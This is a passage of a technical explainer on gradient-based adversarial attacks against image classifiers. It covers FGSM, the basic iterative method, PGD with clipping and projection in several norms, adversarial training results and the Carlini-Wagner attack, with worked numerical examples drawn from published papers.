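# Clipping and shrinking the perturbation bound in iterative gradient attacks

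## Small changes that make a model err, and how they are measured

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known example, a photograph still looks like a panda to people, but a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes) labels it a gibbon. The change is called the perturbation, δ, and the model receives x + δ, where x is the original input. Many methods for finding δ are gradient attacks. They compute how the model's error responds to a tiny change in each entry of the input, move the input in the direction that raises the error, and usually repeat this many times. The attacker also sets a bound, ε, on the size of the perturbation, because otherwise the attacker could simply paste a picture of a gibbon over the panda. Methods differ largely in how they enforce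 this bound and whether they keep it fixed or change it during the attack.

Researchers fooled linear spam filters with small changes to the input as early as 2004, according to the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". On images of handwritten digits, their perturbations reduced a network's accuracy to 0% with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. With random noise of standard deviation 1, the digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

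### What the attacker knows and aims for

NIST sorts attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Gradient attacks are white-box, though they strictly need only the network's architecture and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. With these, the attacker can run backpropagation, the procedure developers use to compute gradients during training. Developers use the gradients to change the weights and lower the error, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. Full access is a strong assumption, which researchers make to test a model against the worst case and because a perturbation computed on one network often makes another network err, as Szegedy and colleagues observed.

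An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer, and a targeted attack only when the model gives the answer the attacker chose. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model confuse two breeds of sled dog. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, found such mistakes uninteresting and instead targeted the class the model rated least likely. The choice of target strongly affects how large a change the attack needs. On handwritten digits, one method that Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* needed a mean change of 1.94 (in Euclidean length) to reach the easiest wrong class, 3.47 to reach a random one and 6.03 to reach the hardest.

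### The size of a change

Four measures of size, or norms, are in common use. For the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) they come out as follows:

- ℓ∞, the largest single change: 0.4
- ℓ2, the Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5
- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes: 0.7
- ℓ0, the number of changed entries: 2

An ℓ∞ bound lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an ℓ0 bound lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount. Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling the perturbation δ leaves its ℓ0 value unchanged.

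Carlini and Wagner warn that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks at the same ℓ∞ bound, ε = 16/255. One left an image visually clean, while stronger attacks left visible colour speckle because they had pushed a large share of the pixels to +ε or −ε.

The altered image must also have valid pixel values. If these run from 0 to 1, every entry must satisfy 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1, which is called the box constraint. A pixel at 0.98 can therefore rise by only 0.02, even if ε allows more. Image files also limit each stored value to one of 256 whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner compute with real numbers, round at the end, and search the neighbouring whole values if rounding spoils the attack.

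### The size of an error

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 2.0 for cat, 0.8 for dog and −1.0 for ship. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which gives cat 0.74. The cross-entropy loss, J, is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability, here 0.30. The loss rises as that probability falls, so an attacker tries to increase it.

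The margin loss, L, is the true class's score minus the best other score, here 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. An attacker tries to lower it. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) defines success as L < 0. For a targeted attack, it replaces the true class with the target class and flips the sign. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. With three classes, a model that gives the true class a probability of 0.45 may be right or wrong, depending on how the other 0.55 is divided. The gradient of cross-entropy also becomes very small where the model is confident. In Carlini and Wagner's measurements, the average gradient of a cross-entropy objective was about a millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example.

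### Two optimisation problems

An attacker can fix the bound and look for the worst loss within it:

maximise J(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

Here y is the true class and ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of δ in the chosen norm. This is the fixed-bound problem. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) make it part of training robust models, where the developer chooses weights that minimize this worst loss.

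Or the attacker can ask for the smallest perturbation that works, which is the minimum-norm problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to L(x + δ) < 0 and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The minimum-norm problem is harder than the fixed-bound problem. Neither constraint in the fixed-bound problem involves the model, so if a step carries δ outside the allowed set, the attacker can bring it back with simple arithmetic: for ℓ∞, clip each entry to the interval from −ε to ε; for ℓ2, rescale δ to length ε; for the box, clip each pixel to the interval from 0 to 1. The minimum-norm problem requires L(x + δ) < 0, which depends on the model's output. Projecting a point onto the set of misclassified inputs would mean finding the nearest misclassified input, which is the problem the attacker set out to solve. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial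 Attacks and Defenses*, give this lack of a simple projection as the reason the minimum-norm problem is harder.

One way to find the smallest successful perturbation is to minimise a weighted sum of size and loss, but the attacker must then search for the weight. The other is to solve the fixed-bound problem at different values of ε. Let m(ε) be the lowest margin that any perturbation of size at most ε can reach. A larger bound allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so m(ε) never rises as ε grows, and the smallest successful perturbation has the size at which m(ε) crosses zero. An attacker can search for that crossing by lowering ε after a success, and can also raise it after a failure. An attack on a real network gives only an upper bound on m(ε), because it may miss the worst perturbation. A success at a given ε therefore proves that the model is vulnerable there, but a failure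 does not prove that it is robust.

For fixed-bound attacks, papers report the attack success rate at ε or the robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly. For minimum-norm attacks, they report the distortion, the size of the final perturbation, usually as a mean over the successes. That mean can mislead because it leaves out the images on which the attack failed. Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack with the margin taken on probabilities and then on raw scores, for the hardest target class in each case. The version using probabilities looked better, with a mean ℓ2 distortion of 2.93 against 6.03, but it succeeded on only 18% of the images, while the version using raw scores succeeded on all of them.

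### Exact answers for a linear model

If the loss were a linear function of the input, both problems would have exact solutions, pixel limits aside. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from there. Write g for the gradient of J with respect to the input. Near x,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

where d is the number of entries. Under an ℓ∞ bound each δᵢ can range from −ε to ε independently of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum term by term. The term gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore

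δ = ε · sign(g),

and it raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method. It costs one forward pass through the model and one backward pass.

The same sum explains why tiny changes do so much damage. In a linear model whose n weights have average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 entries. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, moving each entry by 1/255 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 5.9. Moving each entry by the same amount in a random direction typically shifts the score by about 0.015, because the contributions mostly cancel, which is why the digits survived so much noise.

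The minimum-norm problem yields to the same reasoning. Let g now be the gradient of the margin L. To bring L down to zero, the sum −(g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d) must reach L(x). Hölder's inequality caps that sum at ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where q is the dual exponent of p, given by 1/p + 1/q = 1. So ‖δ‖ₚ must be at least

L(x) / ‖g‖_q,

and a perturbation that lines up with the gradient in the right way attains this value. The ℓ∞ distance thus uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the ℓ1 distance uses the ℓ∞ norm, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the distance from an input to the nearest change of label the local robust radius, and for a linear classifier this formula gives it exactly.

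A model with two inputs makes this concrete. Let

L = 1.2 − 3δ₁ − δ₂,

and ignore pixel limits. The gradient is (−3, −1), with ℓ1 norm 4, ℓ2 norm √10 ≈ 3.162 and ℓ∞ norm 3. The distance to the boundary, where L = 0, is 1.2/4 = 0.3 in ℓ∞, 1.2/3.162 = 0.3795 in ℓ2 and 1.2/3 = 0.4 in ℓ1.

| Norm to minimise | Best δ | Its ℓ∞ size | Its ℓ2 size | Its ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.4243 | 0.6 |
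| ℓ2 | (0.36, 0.12) | 0.36 | 0.3795 | 0.48 |
| ℓ1 | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The perturbation in each row is the smallest of the three in its own norm but not in the other two. The last one changes a single entry, so it is also the smallest in ℓ0. All three land exactly on the decision boundary, so scaling any of them up slightly makes the model err. For the fixed-bound problem in ℓ∞, the lowest margin an attack can reach is m(ε) = 1.2 − 4ε. The attack fails at a bound of 0.25, where this margin is 0.2, and succeeds at 0.35, where it is −0.2.

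### How well the linear picture fits real networks

The fast gradient sign method is exact for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. The method also worked on deep networks, which are not linear. At the same ε, a deep maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. For the panda image, ε was only 0.007.

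The error of the linear approximation depends on how fast the gradient changes. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the approximation differs from the true loss by at most (β/2)‖δ‖₂², which equals (β/2)dε² when all d entries of δ are ±ε. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge from language models, derives this error bound for perturbations of a model's internal features. When ε doubles, the predicted gain doubles but the possible error quadruples, so a single step is trustworthy for small ε and becomes less so as ε grows.

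*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) deals with this by repeating the distance calculation. The attack linearises the network at the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of the linear model, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, but each took 800 milliseconds to compute instead of 80. On smaller datasets, the fast gradient sign method's perturbations were between three and a half and about five times as large as DeepFool's. Part of the gap arises because the comparison used one ε per dataset, large enough to fool the model on 90% of the images, so the easy images were perturbed far more than necessary. Measuring an ℓ∞ step in ℓ2 has a smaller effect than one might expect. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the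 sign step is only about 25% longer than the best ℓ2 step for the same linear model.

The size of any successful perturbation is an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses the one-step method to find this limit because it takes little compute. As a bounded attack, the method gains little from larger bounds until they are very large. Kurakin and colleagues applied it to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Even the smallest bounds halved the model's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32, although a linear loss would have kept rising, and fell towards zero only near ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. Taking many steps of one grey level each, and clipping after every step, lowered accuracy more at every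 bound below 48.

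## Clipping after every step: 2016 to 2018

The attack with many steps of one grey level each is the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues. It repeats the fast gradient sign method with a step size α smaller than ε, recomputes the gradient at every new point, and clips after every step:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))).

Here ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. With pixels from 0 to 255, the clip sets each pixel to

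min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}},

where x is the pixel's original value and x′ its value after the step. A pixel that starts at 250 can therefore take any value from 234 to 255 when ε = 16. For a targeted attack, Kurakin and colleagues compute the loss for the target class and step the other way, so that this loss falls.

They set the step size α to 1 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 20 at ε = 16 and 36 at ε = 32. They chose this rule by judgement. A pixel needs ε steps to move from its original value to the edge of its interval, and the few extra steps let the attack readjust there without much more computation. Because of the extra steps, the attack has to clip the perturbation to ±ε. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with T steps of size ε/T,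 in which no pixel can move further than ε, so the attack only has to clip to the valid pixel range.

The two-input model from the previous section, L = 1.2 − 3δ₁ − δ₂, illustrates clipping. The attacker wants to lower L, so each sign step adds α = 0.1 to both δ₁ and δ₂.

| Step | δ at ε = 0.25 | L | δ at ε = 0.35 | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.2 | (0, 0) | 1.2 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 |
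| 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.2 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0 |
| 4 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.2 | (0.35, 0.35) | −0.2 |

The allowed perturbations form a square around the original input. At ε = 0.25 the attack reaches a corner of the square at step 3 and stays there, because clipping undoes each further step. It fails with L = 0.2. At ε = 0.35 it reaches the decision boundary at step 3 and crosses it at step 4, ending with L = −0.2. In a deep network the signs of the gradient can change between steps, and Kurakin and colleagues noticed that their iterative attacks did not always end on the edge of the allowed set.

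### Photographs of altered images

Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations still worked in photographs. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a hand-held phone, cropped the pictures automatically, and ran the same ImageNet classifier on them. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of images labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it that the classifier labelled correctly again in the photograph.

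Each combination of method and bound used 102 images. In one set of tests these were random. In the other, the researchers kept only images whose clean version the classifier got right and whose altered version it got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8. An attacker with access to the model could make the same selection. The destruction rates were:

| Method | ε | Random images | Selected images |
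|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 4 | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| One step | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |

With about a hundred images per test, a gap of a few points means little, but the three methods came out in this order at all four bounds and in both sets. At ε = 16, photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. On the random image files, the classifier was 28.4% accurate after the basic iterative method and 36.3% after the one-step method. On the photographs, it was 49.0% accurate after the iterative method and 36.4% after the one-step method.

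Kurakin and colleagues explain this by the kind of perturbation each method finds. The one-step method moves essentially every pixel by the full ε in a direction computed once. The iterative methods make finer changes that depend on one another and on exact pixel values, and printing and photographing blur them. The results on selected images support this explanation. Selecting confident successes helped the one-step method, as expected, but at ε = 16 it raised the basic iterative method's destruction rate from 40.4% to 60.0%, apparently because the high confidence came from the most delicate adjustments.

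A further test applied artificial distortions to adversarial versions of 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the successful one-step and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods.

### Random starts and restarts

Mądry and colleagues used almost the same attack under the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its update is

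xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))),

where Π moves a point to the nearest point of the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ bound, Π is the clip. The difference lies in the start. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, a description of a software library of attacks, gives the two methods equivalent updates, but the basic iterative method begins at x and PGD begins at x plus uniform random noise between −ε and ε. Many authors ignore the distinction: Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write that the basic iterative method now usually goes by the name PGD.

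A random start lets the attacker run the attack several times from different points, called restarts, and keep the worst result for the model. Restarts don't change the result in the two-input model, where an attack at ε = 0.25 that starts at (−0.25, 0.1) reaches the same corner after five steps. A random start can double the distance a pixel has to move, since the pixel may begin at −ε and have to reach +ε. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, therefore doubled the step size from ε/40 to 2ε/40 when they ran 40 steps from random starts.

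In a deep network, gradient attacks from different starting points can reach different local maxima of the loss. To study how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random points. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. From this the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find inputs with a much higher loss than PGD does, so a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule out isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient steps rarely reach.

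### Training against the attack

The conjecture made PGD a natural tool for adversarial training, which trains models to be robust to attacks. For each batch of training images, the developer runs the attack on every image and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The gradient for this update is computed as if the altered images were fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

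For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. They did not use restarts, because each image gets a new random start every time it is used in training. At large bounds, networks trained against the one-step attack learned to resist its narrow range of perturbations but had no defence against PGD. Networks that were too small gave every image the same label when trained with PGD.

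The best networks reached these accuracies on the test images:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

With ordinary training, an MNIST network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% accuracy under the one-step attack alone. The table also shows that robust accuracy depends on how many steps and restarts the attack uses. On MNIST, 20 runs of 100 steps took 50 times as many gradient computations as one run of 40 steps and lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 points. Maini and colleagues also found that using up to ten restarts lowered the accuracy of their models by 5 to 10 points.

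Later attacks lowered these accuracies slightly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD with a minimum-norm attack and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Against AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 model kept 44.04% accuracy. The earlier figure they list for it is 47.04%, slightly higher than the 45.8% in the 2017 experiments. The MNIST model kept 88.50%, down from 89.62%. By comparison, 13 of the 49 non-random models they tested lost more than 10 points. The CIFAR-10 result supported the conjecture about gradient attacks, but on MNIST the strongest single attack was Square Attack. Croce and Hein attribute the weakness of ordinary PGD partly to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

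Accuracy is much lower outside the bound used in training. Maini and colleagues trained an MNIST network of the same design against ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3. It kept 90.3% accuracy under such attacks, but only 13.6% under ℓ2 attacks of size 2.0 and 4.2% under ℓ1 attacks of size 10. Mądry and colleagues had reported quite good accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations as large as 4.5, but they had measured it with PGD, which relies on gradients, and the network's gradients were unhelpful. In the tests by Maini and colleagues, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 2.0 was 68.8% with PGD but 18.2% with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions.

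The developer also cannot simply train with a larger bound. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey. In Sharma and Chen's experiments, training on MNIST failed at a smaller bound. At ε = 0.3 the network classified 98.16% of clean images and 91.14% of attacked ones correctly, but at ε = 0.4 both figures were 11.35%. This is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network was labelling every image a 1.

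### Projection in each norm

The nearest allowed point is easy to compute in all four norms. In each case, a perturbation that already satisfies the bound stays unchanged. Otherwise the attacker clips each entry for ℓ∞ and rescales δ to length ε for ℓ2, as before. The other two projections work as follows:

- **ℓ1:** reduce the absolute value of every entry by the same amount θ, and set entries smaller than θ to zero.
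- **ℓ0:** keep the k entries with the largest absolute values, where k is the number of changes allowed, and set the rest to zero. The squared distance moved is the sum of the squares of the dropped entries, so dropping the smallest ones is best.

Only the ℓ1 case needs an algorithm, since θ depends on which entries survive. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, developed it for training models with few non-zero weights. Write wᵢ for the absolute value of entry i after projection. The task is to minimise ½ Σ(wᵢ − |δᵢ|)² subject to Σwᵢ = ε and wᵢ ≥ 0. Adding θ(Σwᵢ − ε) to the objective and setting the derivative to zero gives wᵢ = |δᵢ| − θ for every entry that stays positive, with the same θ for all of them. The surviving entries are therefore the largest ones, and only their number, ρ, is unknown. The algorithm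 has four steps:

1. Sort the absolute values in descending order: γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ … ≥ γ_d.
2. Let ρ be the largest j for which γⱼ − (γ₁ + … + γⱼ − ε)/j is positive.
3. Set θ = (γ₁ + … + γ_ρ − ε)/ρ.
4. Replace each δᵢ with sign(δᵢ) · max(|δᵢ| − θ, 0).

Take δ = (0.5, −0.3, 0.05) and ε = 0.6. The expression in step 2 is 0.6 for j = 1, 0.2 for j = 2 and about −0.03 for j = 3, so ρ = 2 and θ = (0.8 − 0.6)/2 = 0.1. The result is (0.4, −0.2, 0). The four projections of this δ are:

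| Norm | Bound | Projected δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.4 | (0.4, −0.3, 0.05) |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | (0.342, −0.205, 0.034) |
| ℓ1 | 0.6 | (0.4, −0.2, 0) |
| ℓ0 | 1 entry | (0.5, 0, 0) |

Sorting d entries takes time proportional to d log d. Duchi and colleagues also give a version that finds θ without sorting, in expected time proportional to d. Maini and colleagues reprint the sorting algorithm for use in attacks, but the last line of their version subtracts θ from the sorted values instead of from each entry's own absolute value, so copying it literally gives wrong results.

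The step also changes with the norm. For ℓ2, PGD moves a distance α along the gradient. For ℓ1, the steepest step of a given size changes only the entry with the largest gradient. That is slow on an image with thousands of entries, so Maini and colleagues spread each step over a random number of entries between 5 and 20.

### Pixel limits and the order of operations

An attack on images has to satisfy both the norm bound and the pixel limits. The pixel limits add no difficulty for ℓ∞, because pixel i must lie between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε and also between 0 and 1, so its allowed values form one interval, from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). The squared distance to an allowed image is a sum with one term per pixel, and no constraint links one pixel to another, so moving each pixel to the nearest point of its own interval gives the nearest allowed image. The two clips can run in either order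 because both intervals contain xᵢ and so overlap. Tao and colleagues likewise identify the clip of Kurakin and colleagues as the projection onto the intersection of the two sets.

Under the other three norms, how much one pixel can change depends on the changes to the others. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.9 and 0.5, the attack's unconstrained change is (0.4, 0.3), and the ℓ1 bound is 0.3. The first pixel can increase by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum value of 1.

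| Method | Resulting δ | ℓ1 size | Distance from (0.4, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, then clip pixels | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.361 |
| Clip pixels, then project | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.3 | 0.354 |
| Exact projection | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.316 |

All three results satisfy both the norm bound and the pixel limits. Clipping a pixel to its limits never increases its change, so it cannot break the norm bound, and shrinking a change never moves a valid pixel outside its limits. But projecting first uses part of the bound on a change that the pixel clip then cancels, which leaves a third of the bound unused. If clipping comes first, the projection shrinks the first pixel's change below the small amount its limits allowed. The exact method caps each pixel's change at the room available and chooses θ so that the capped changes add up to ε. Here θ = 0.1.

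Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, derived this exact projection and showed that it takes about as long as the ordinary one. They also proved that the approximation, projecting first and then clipping, never ends further from the original image in ℓ1 than the exact projection does, and under mild conditions ends strictly closer. In simulations with steps that changed fewer than 50 entries, the exact projection stayed on the edge of the ℓ1 ball, while the approximation landed far inside. Two earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD, including one by Maini and colleagues, had used the approximation and so could hardly explore parts of the allowed set. Replacing it with the exact projection strengthened nearly every attack they tested, although the gain for the two older attacks was slight. The problem is worst for ℓ1 because its usual bounds are large. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ1 bound is 12, enough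 to change 12 entries from 0 to 1, while the usual ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 usually reaches a pixel limit only in very dark or bright areas.

The ℓ2 case has the same structure, with a common scaling factor in place of θ. In ℓ0, the pixel limits can change which entries to keep. If a pixel at 0.95 is due to rise by 0.5, it can rise only by 0.05, and keeping that change reduces the squared distance by 0.5² − 0.45² = 0.0475. A change of 0.3 that fits within the limits reduces it by 0.09, so it is the better one to keep, even though 0.3 is less than 0.5.

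### Using the whole bound

A fixed-bound attack maximises the loss but does not minimise the perturbation. In the two-input model, any equal change of more than 0.3 to both entries causes an error, but the attack goes to (0.35, 0.35) at ε = 0.35 and would go to (0.5, 0.5) at ε = 0.5, lowering L to −0.8. Stopping at the first error would only partly fix this. With steps of 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the attack would still stop at (0.4, 0.4).

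Sharma and Chen attacked the robust MNIST model with perturbations that they computed on three undefended networks. PGD reached its best untargeted success rate, 99.9%, at ε = 0.8, with a mean ℓ1 distortion of 270.5. An attack that penalises the ℓ1 and ℓ2 size of the perturbation succeeded on 99.6% of the images with a mean ℓ1 distortion of 57.7, although it changed some pixels almost completely. PGD rarely succeeded at ε = 0.3, and its noise was plainly visible even then.

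The size of a PGD perturbation therefore reflects the attacker's choice of ε and is only weak evidence of how close the input is to the decision boundary. In the two-input model, the runs at 0.25 and 0.35 show only that the distance to the boundary is between those two values.

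## The first threshold lowered in rounds: Carlini and Wagner, 2016 to 2017

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the distance itself in 2013. They minimised a weighted sum of the squared ℓ2 size and the cross-entropy loss for a target class, and repeated the search with different weights. Carlini and Wagner took up the idea in 2016 to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks solve

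minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ) over δ, subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1,

where f is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the target class. They tried seven choices of f, and the most effective was

f(x + δ) = max(L(x + δ), 0),

with L the targeted margin loss on raw scores. Once the attack succeeds, f is zero and only the size is left to reduce.

### Searching for the weight c

The constant c sets how much the loss counts relative to the size of the perturbation. In the earlier two-input model, L = 1.2 − 3δ₁ − δ₂, and we can measure size by δ₁² + δ₂². While L is positive, the weighted sum is smallest at δ = (1.5c, 0.5c), where L = 1.2 − 5c. At c = 0.1 the minimum is at (0.15, 0.05), and the attack fails because L is still 0.7. At c = 0.24 the minimum reaches the decision boundary at (0.36, 0.12), the boundary point closest to the original input in ℓ2 distance. For larger c it stays there,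 because f is already zero at the boundary and going further only adds size.

When Carlini and Wagner varied c from 0.01 to 100 on an MNIST network, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations were larger. With a large c, the first gradient steps follow the direction in which f falls fastest and ignore the size of the perturbation, so the descent ends at a worse solution. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. The result was within 5% of the best they found for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

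Searching for c takes a lot of computation. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per attack and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a gradient method with momentum, for each, or 200,000 steps in total. Adam usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps. Rony and colleagues considered the ℓ2 version too slow for adversarial training, and their own attack, DDN, does not search for c.

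A single c also has to work along the whole path from the original image to the boundary. To move δ at all, c must exceed the inverse of f's gradient at the original image. For one f that used the target class's probability, c averaged about a million, which is far too large near the boundary, where the gradient is much stronger. Raw scores change almost linearly along the path, so one c works throughout when f uses them.

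Attacks using raw scores also defeated defensive distillation. In this defense, the developer divides the network's raw scores by a constant, here 100, during training and removes the division afterwards. The network learns to compensate by producing much larger scores, with a mean ℓ1 size of 482, against 5.8 in an ordinary network. The softmax function then gives probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that their gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Attacks that rely on this gradient make no progress, but the margin on raw scores still has a usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks all succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks.

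### Three ways to keep pixels valid

The size term replaces a norm bound, but the attack must still keep pixel values within their limits. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of doing this.

**Projecting after each step** means clipping every pixel to the interval from 0 to 1, as in PGD. This can work poorly with momentum, where each step follows a running average of past gradients, because the clip changes the pixel but not the average. Suppose a pixel is at 1 and its average is +0.05. The gradient then reverses, and at each step the optimiser keeps 90% of the average and adds −0.01. The next three steps are +0.035, +0.0215 and +0.009, and the clip cancels them all, so the pixel doesn't move down until the fourth step.

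**Clipping inside the loss** leaves the optimiser's variable free and computes f on a clipped copy of the image. If the variable for a pixel is 1.3, the model receives 1. Lowering the variable to 1.2 does not change the model's output, so the derivative of f is zero. The gradient of f therefore does not move the variable towards 0.8, even if that value would lower f.

**Changing the variable** replaces each pixel by a function that cannot leave the interval:

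xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The optimiser works on w, which can be any real number. The derivative of a pixel's value with respect to w is never zero, but it becomes small near black and white. Raising w by 0.01 raises a mid-grey pixel by 0.005 and a pixel at 0.98 by only 0.0004. A pure black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so programs shrink the range slightly first. *attack_cw.py*, an implementation based on Carlini's published code, multiplies the range by 0.999999, which puts a black pixel at w ≈ −7.25, where the derivative is about a millionth. Adam partly makes up for the small derivatives by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient.

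With the best f, all three methods succeeded on all 1,000 random MNIST cases. The mean ℓ2 distortions were:

| Target class | Change of variable | Clipping inside the loss | Projecting after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Random | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

Clipping inside the loss gave perturbations 12% to 27% larger than the better of the other two methods. Projection did slightly better than the change of variable for random and hard targets, so its trouble with momentum had little effect here. Carlini and Wagner still used the change of variable in their attacks. The choice of method mattered more when f was poor. When f took the margin on probabilities and the attack aimed at the hardest target, the success rate was 18% with the change of variable, 40% with clipping inside the loss and 53% with projection.

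### From ℓ2 and ℓ0 to ℓ∞

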